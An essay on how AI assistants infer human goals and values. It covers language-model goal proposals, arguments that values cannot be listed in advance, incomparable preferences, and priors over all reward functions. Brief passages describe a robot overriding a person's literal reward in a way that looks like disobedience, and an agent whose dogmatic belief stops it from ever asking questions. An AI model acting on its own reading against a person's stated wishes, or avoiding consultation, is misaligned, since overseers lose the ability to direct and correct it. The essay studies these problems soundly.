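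A ready-made language model proposes whatever its earlier training makes likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to propose goals that explain what people do, without telling it anybody's real goal. At each step, the model writes several hypotheses m1, m2, … and gives them probabilities q1, q2, … that sum to 1. Its training reward is

R = Σi qi · ln( P(actions | mi) · P(mi) ) − Σi qi · ln qi.

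A planner or another language model estimates how likely the observed actions are under each hypothesis. P(mi) is a prior, which in the household task reflects how sensible the goal seems. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several hypotheses instead of putting it all on one.

The formula can be used to calculate how much reward the model loses by leaving out a goal. For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities are proportional to the products P(actions | mi) · P(mi), and it then equals the logarithm of the sum of those products. If three goals have products of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the highest possible reward is log 0.10, and leaving out the third goal lowers it to log 0.09.

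| Goals proposed | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| All three | ln 0.10 ≈ −2.30 |
| All but the least likely | ln 0.09 ≈ −2.41 |
| All but the most likely | ln 0.04 ≈ −3.22 |

The penalty for leaving out the most likely goal is nearly nine times the penalty for leaving out the least likely one. Training should therefore make the model much better at including common goals, but gives it only a weak incentive to include rare ones. The prior also favors common goals. It prevents the model from explaining everything with a goal that includes every object in the house, but it also gives a very low score to putting an apple in the dishwasher, whatever the person's reason.

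Zhang and colleagues measured speedup, the time a task takes without help divided by the time it takes with help, minus one. In simulated homes, the model Qwen3-4B gave a speedup of 2.3 per cent before training and 19.1 per cent afterwards, slightly more than the much larger Gemini 3 Flash (17.7 per cent). The speedup fell to 10.3 per cent when the trained model could offer only one hypothesis, and to 5.2 per cent without the reward for spreading probability. Much of the benefit therefore came from considering several possible goals.

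Twelve people then did household tasks in the same simulator. The trained model gave them a speedup of 19.7 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the untrained one and 23.4 per cent for Gemini. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant.

A simpler test, in which a simulated person wants to put two coloured blocks together, showed a drawback of generating new goals at every step. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their predictions so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block in time. The trained models gave speedups of 23 to 24.5 per cent.

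Both tasks were less open-ended than GOOD's. Eight blocks make only 28 possible pairs, and the model proposed two at a time. In the homes, the prompt limited the person's activity to five types: setting a table, filling the dishwasher, filling the fridge, preparing food or watching television. The required answer format allowed no others. The model chose the objects, numbers and places within these types, but its reward set could not include a goal such as watering the plants.

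### Goals that the model never proposes

Suppose the person with the stockpot wants to dye a shirt. The language model proposes soup, stew and pasta, and has a 1 per cent chance of naming the shirt in each proposal. If the proposals are independent, the chance that N of them all miss a goal with probability p is

(1 − p)^N,

which is 86 per cent for 15 proposals. That is about the number that *BED-LLM* (2025) aims for at each turn when it questions people about things such as their taste in films, and it sometimes gets fewer, because the model cannot always think of enough candidates that fit the earlier answers. If p is zero, no number of proposals will help.

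With a fixed list, p stays at zero, but when a language model proposes the goals, p can change as soon as the person fetches a packet of dye or mentions the shirt. The goal may then appear in the next round. This helps only if the clue comes before the agent has filled the pot with stock.

Drawing more proposals from a language model adds new ones slowly when a few answers have most of the probability. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if K answers share a fraction α of the probability, N draws produce at most K + N · (1 − α) different answers on average. If five answers share 95 per cent, 20 draws produce at most six different answers on average. The researchers tested models such as GPT-5 on scientific puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. The models' answers were often valid, but as the number of valid answers grew, the models repeated answers more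 and found a smaller share of the possibilities. Changing the sampling method partly reduced the problem. Newer models may repeat answers less, and a shopping assistant does not need to find every possible basket, but it is most likely to miss the unusual ones.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, measured more directly how often a model fails to identify what somebody wants. They took standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks, and hid some of a person's goals from the model. They gave it the remaining goals, the plan the person expected, and the person's mistaken picture of the starting situation. The best model in the main results, Qwen3.5-27B, named between 44 and 75 per cent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It named all of them, without adding false ones, in 15 to 56 per cent of cases. None of the models asked a question unless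 the researchers told them to, although asking greatly improved the results in some types of problem. The models were fairly small, and formal planning goals differ from a request for dinner, so the figures do not carry over directly to GOOD or BALI.

A system can also wait for its list of hypotheses to fail before asking a language model for more. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) studies a program that learns the meanings of unknown words by crossing out hypotheses that conflict with what it observes. With a fixed set of possible meanings, it left two difficult words unresolved in all 30 runs. Crossing out failed hypotheses kept it from settling on a wrong meaning, whereas Bayes' rule would have shared the probability among whatever was left. In another version, a language model proposes up to five new rules when the set is empty. The program checks each rule against everything it has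 seen and puts the survivors through four new tests before accepting them. This version resolved more of the difficult words. People's actions are noisier than these observations, so an assistant that crossed out a goal after one odd move would soon cross out the right one.

The assistants in these experiments also only have to learn what somebody wants at the moment, such as a meal, a tidy desk or an open oven. The person can see the result within minutes and object to it. GOOD's profiles include a shopper who cares about sustainability, but the agent only has to find that shopper a suitable dinner. In the open-universe game, an item stops being a goal once it is in the basket, whereas a wish to waste less also applies to every later purchase. The shopper may not yet know how much convenience they would give up to waste less.

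## Arguments that human values cannot be listed in advance

There are four arguments that designers cannot list human values in advance, but only some of them show that there may be no reward function to list. The assistance game assumes that the person knows θ from the start, so it cannot represent a shopper who has yet to decide how much convenience they would give up to waste less. A longer list would solve the problem if the designers had left out the shopper's answer, but not if the shopper has no answer yet.

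### Questions without a settled answer

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that the person knows θ. He argues that people have many partial models of the world and clear preferences within each one. Their concepts are reliable only in familiar situations, and what they say they want simplifies whatever model they have in mind at the time. A complete reward function would have to come from some process that combines these partial models and preferences.

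Armstrong imagines an AI that asks a person what they really want. The person says money, and when the AI asks whether they are sure, they say yes. Suppose the AI starts with a 1 per cent probability that money is all the person cares about. It assumes that people know their own reward, so it gives each answer a probability of 99 per cent if money is all they care about and 1 per cent otherwise. The first answer raises the AI's initial probability to 50 per cent, and the second raises it to 99 per cent.

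Another AI might treat "money" as shorthand, and expect someone with many other wishes to give that answer 60 per cent of the time. After hearing it twice, the AI would think it only 2.7 per cent likely that the person wanted nothing but money. It would then have a reason to ask, for example, whether the person would still want the money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

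Both AIs have the person's real wishes on their lists, so the first one fails because of its human model. The reward set itself is inadequate only if the result depends on how the person combines the pieces. Suppose the shopper would give up an hour a week after a conversation that began with landfill, but only ten minutes after one that began with tired parents, and would stand by either answer. Nothing about the shopper before the conversation makes one of these answers the true θ, and an agent that chooses the questions therefore determines which answer the shopper gives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports the premise by arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

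The best reply is to let θ stand for what the person would conclude after reflection, and to treat the person as uncertain about it too, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* already does. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that generates new values from existing ones, so an AI can fill gaps by inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the shopper dislikes waste out of concern for future generations, the AI can predict their view of a kind of packaging that nobody has asked them about. Designers would then need the rules that generate values, and these may be much shorter than a list of the values themselves.

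This works if reflection leads to one result, but if it can lead to several, somebody has to choose the procedure, and observing the shopper cannot show which one to choose. Armstrong accepts that assuming a known θ is harmless in many circumstances, and a kitchen with four recipes is probably one of them.

### Values about things that may not exist

The shopper might have a settled wish and still be unable to give it to an AI, because the wish refers to concepts in the shopper's own model of the world. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, where he treats a person as an ideal Bayesian reasoner to leave human bias out of the argument. The person's values depend on latent variables, such as trees or other people's happiness, which the person infers instead of observing directly. People care about the true state of these things, not only their own estimate of it.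 But the variables in one model may correspond to nothing in another model, or to nothing in the world.

In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country. The person gives a low rank to worlds where the pictures happen to show mass graves, mostly in news reports, and doesn't notice the killing in the others. The AI concludes that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. Observing more choices would not necessarily correct this mistake, because a person may care about the happiness of people whom none of their choices will ever affect, and those choices cannot show how much they care.

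A harder case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so the person's reward function would have no input.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies an earlier version of the problem, in which an agent replaces its own model of the world. If U gives a value to each state in the old model, and φ translates each new state into an old one, then the new utility is

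U_new(s) = U(φ(s)).

The paper proposes choosing φ so that the two models make similar predictions about the agent's observations, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This could work well for trees, since many arrangements of cells would translate into "healthy tree". It could go wrong with ghosts. Suppose the person thinks that unhappy ghosts make the floorboards creak, while the AI's model attributes the creaking to loose nails. A translation that preserves predictions would match loose nails with unhappy ghosts, so the AI would treat mending the floor as a way to make the ghosts happy.

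Wentworth expects many concepts to translate better than this. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien could recognise the pattern. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, formalises this idea with theorems that give conditions under which one agent's latent variables must be a function of another's. This still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the evidence so far suggests that the concepts inside neural networks are not totally alien.

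The theorems assume that both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. That is a reasonable approximation for two people looking at a tree, but not for a person who believes in ghosts and an AI that doesn't, or for a person and an AI that understands the world far better. In *The Plan*, a 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says his main focus has since shifted.

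The argument therefore covers two situations. If the concept matches something real, the reward is merely missing, and the AI can add it once it finds the match, as the robot arm did when it learned a new feature. If the concept matches nothing, no reward defined on the real world is correct until the person decides what they want instead. People have practice at this, since they often discover that something they cared about doesn't exist, and an AI could ask them how to proceed.

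### Two reversed switches

A person and a robot can share all their concepts but disagree about what an action does. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, prove that in some such cases no reward function satisfies both the person's model and the robot's. They treat a reward as a tool for getting the robot to do something, and what the person really wants as a set of expectations about which states the robot will visit. The person accepts a reward function if, in their own model, every plan they think the robot might choose meets these expectations. The reward is misspecified if the robot could follow it perfectly in its own model and still violate an expectation.

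In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, the robot can press one of two switches, after which it reaches either a safe state or an unsafe one and can take no further action. The person wants it to reach the safe state and thinks the left switch leads there, but the right one does. Rewards are defined on pairs of states and actions, so a reward function here consists of two numbers, a for pressing left and b for pressing right.

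| Reward | What the robot does | Result in the person's model | Result in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | Presses left | Safe | Unsafe |
| a < b | Presses right | Unsafe | Safe |
| a = b | May press either | Safe or unsafe | Safe or unsafe |

The person would accept the first reward, but it would lead the robot to the unsafe state. The second would work, but the person would reject it. A tie would also fail, because even if the person trusted the robot to break it by pressing left, that would be the wrong switch. These cases cover all the possible numbers, so even a complete list of rewards of this form would not contain a suitable one.

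The result depends heavily on the form of the reward. Suppose the game lasted one more step and the robot earned 1 for being in the safe state. The person would expect the robot to press left and the robot would press right, but the same reward would lead to safety in both models. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attached rewards only to states. The example shows that a reward for an action may express a person's wish in one model but not in another. It does not show that no reward function can express the wish, although other disagreements between models may be harder to repair.

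Mechergui and Sreedharan's own answer is for the robot to work backwards from the reward to the expectations. Any state that no optimal plan visits in the person's model might be forbidden, and any state that every optimal plan visits might be a goal. If the person sets a above b, the robot infers that the safe state may be a goal and the unsafe one may be forbidden. It then presses right. (To the person, this will look like disobedience.)

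If no plan satisfies all the possible expectations, the robot asks about particular states. On simulated grids it needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the map. A comparison method adapted from inverse reward design asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But the robot was given the person's mistaken model in advance, and a real robot would have to learn it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) takes a related approach, using a model of what human evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback.

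### Choices with no common scale

All the reward functions so far give each outcome a single number, so of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that human preferences often have gaps, where a person neither prefers one outcome nor considers the two equal. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom.

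In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) describes the usual test for such a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose a person has no preference between staying in their country and moving to another, and then the salary in the new country rises slightly. If the two options had been equal, at 10 points each, moving would now be worth perhaps 10.1 and the person would prefer it. If they still have no preference, the options were not equal. No assignment of numbers can describe this person's preferences, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

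An assistant that makes such a person choose will misread them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model somebody with two utilities who, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing the first option is approximately

Φ( (t·Δ1 + (1 − t)·Δ2) / (τ·|Δ1 − Δ2|) ),

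where Δ1 and Δ2 are the first option's advantages on the two utilities, t is the average weight on the first utility, τ is how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose staying is better by 1 for freedom and worse by 1 for security, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. The person stays half the time. If the better salary makes staying worse by 1.1 for security instead of 1, they stay about 41 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes a single noisy reward will infer a slight preference for moving and, if it acts for the person, will move every time.

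The misreading also weakens deference. As in the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the person's utility has no reason to consult somebody who appears to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if people can say they cannot compare two options and each option has a list of values instead of one. No other action is then better than deferring to a rational person. But when neither option is at least as good as the other on every value, the robot has no basis for choosing.

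Uncertainty over ordinary rewards is not a substitute for representing a person who holds two values at once. Suppose an assistant gives equal probability to a reward for freedom, which scores staying 1 and moving 0, and a reward for security, which scores staying 0 and moving 1. If a better salary raises the security score for moving to 1.1, the averages are 0.5 for staying and 0.55 for moving, so the assistant chooses moving. It treats the person's two values as two guesses about a single value, and expects further evidence to show which guess is right.

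Wang points out that lists of values have their own weakness, which is that they cannot distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Three apples and four oranges are more apples but fewer oranges than one apple and seven oranges, so neither bundle is better on both counts. This is true whether a person likes the bundles equally or cannot compare them. It is also true of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which nobody finds hard to compare. An assistant that relied on lists alone would therefore treat every trade-off of this kind as a hard choice.

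The best defence of a single number is that it is a useful approximation. *Beyond Preferences* grants that reward functions are practical because they are compact, and Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. A minority of philosophers hold that people facing hard choices don't know which option is better, in which case a suitable reward does exist. Wang and most philosophers in the field disagree, because a choice can remain hard even when the person knows exactly what each option would bring.

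Some other preferences only appear to have no reward function. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot value keeping a promise unless the state includes a record of the promise. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* warns against assuming that such rewards can express every reasonable preference because of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result that consistent preferences can be represented by utilities. Adding the record to the state, however, makes this an ordinary case of a reward missing from the set.

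### A prior over every computable reward

Designers could try to avoid omissions altogether by giving some probability to every reward function that a computer program can calculate. As the LessWrong reference page *value learning* recounts, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the agent's experience. His model was AIXI, a theoretical agent that does the same for every computable environment. A common choice of prior favours short programs:

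P(R | h) ∝ 2^(−ℓ(R)) · P(h | R),

where ℓ(R) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the reward R, and h is everything the agent has observed.

Longer rewards get a much lower prior probability, but never zero. A reward that takes 1,000 more bits than its rival starts with odds of about 1 to 10^301. If each observation triples its odds, as opening the cupboard did for tea, it catches up after 631 observations. Soup, the four-block tower and the wish to build one's own roof would all have coverage. Russell's reply to Yudkowsky depends on this kind of prior. It deals with some of the four arguments better than others.

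| Situation | Does a suitable reward exist? | Would this prior include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection would give the person one answer | Yes, but the person does not know it yet | Yes, if it is computable |
| Reflection could give several answers | Not until somebody chooses how to reflect | No |
| The person's concept matches something real | Yes | Yes, if it is computable |
| The person's concept matches nothing | Not until the person revises the wish | No |
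| The switches are reversed | Yes, if rewards can depend on outcomes | Yes, on the same condition |
| The person cannot compare the options | Not as a single number | Only if programs can also answer "neither" |

Even if a prior includes the right reward, nobody can use that prior directly. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) says that AIXI's main drawback is that no computer can calculate what it would do. He constructs a version with limits on time and program length, but at a length of 1,000 bits there are 2^1000 strings to consider. A practical system would have to search a small part of the space and could miss the right reward, as could assistants that ask a language model for candidate goals.

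Including every possibility also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, under which AIXI strongly believes that it will never receive reward again if it stops behaving in a certain way. As long as that behaviour earns reasonable reward, the agent never stops and never finds out that its belief was wrong. Similarly, an assistant that strongly believed that asking a question would end all its future reward would never ask one.

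The deeper difficulty is the term P(h | R), the probability of the person's behaviour if R is their reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, even if that planner ignores the reward. So an agent that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation still cannot rule out any reward.

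A preference for simple explanations does not fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. An explanation that separates real values from mistakes contains more information, so it has to be longer. Reversing both its reward and its planner also gives an opposite explanation of about the same length. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than the one about habit, the odds against it are about 10^30 to 1. No observation can change those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour, as with the two people who always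 drank tea for opposite reasons. The reward that started 1,000 bits behind could catch up only because its predictions were better.

The result is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know which explanation was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot provide. The designers of the toy agents included one in the human model by assuming that people usually choose better actions, which ruled out the person who always fails.

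*Beyond Preferences* proposes the richer assumption that people make rational use of limited time and computing power. This would explain many mistakes without a long list of biases, and it counts against the idea that people systematically defeat their own purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

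### Keeping pace with AI

The problem may not need a complete solution. After a discussion with Russell, Paul Christiano summarised Russell's view that inferring human values may be hard even with unlimited data and computing power, but that cognitive science might keep up with AI. On this view, people at each stage would have a good enough account of human values and would be happy for AI systems to act on the best prior anyone could write at the time.

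Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He doubts it would work permanently, and he takes the argument about fully updated deference to show that uncertainty about rewards does not avoid the basic difficulty in the limit. In his post on the easy goal inference problem, he writes that cognitive scientists might find an answer but are much more likely to report "Your question wasn't well defined." If researchers did find a principled account of what the brain optimises, he thinks the most likely candidate would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue.

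Christiano also expects ordinary progress in AI to make systems good at predicting people, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that good prediction would not separate real values from mistakes. To keep pace in Russell's sense, cognitive science would also have to improve the assumptions about which human actions are mistakes, and people would have to agree on those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give one reason for hope. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

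It might be enough for an AI to learn to accept correction. Christiano considers it plausible that an AI could learn this from the kind of limited value learning that already works in simple domains. It would need to learn that people want to be able to stop and change it, and it could do so while many of the other things they want were still missing from its list or undecided.
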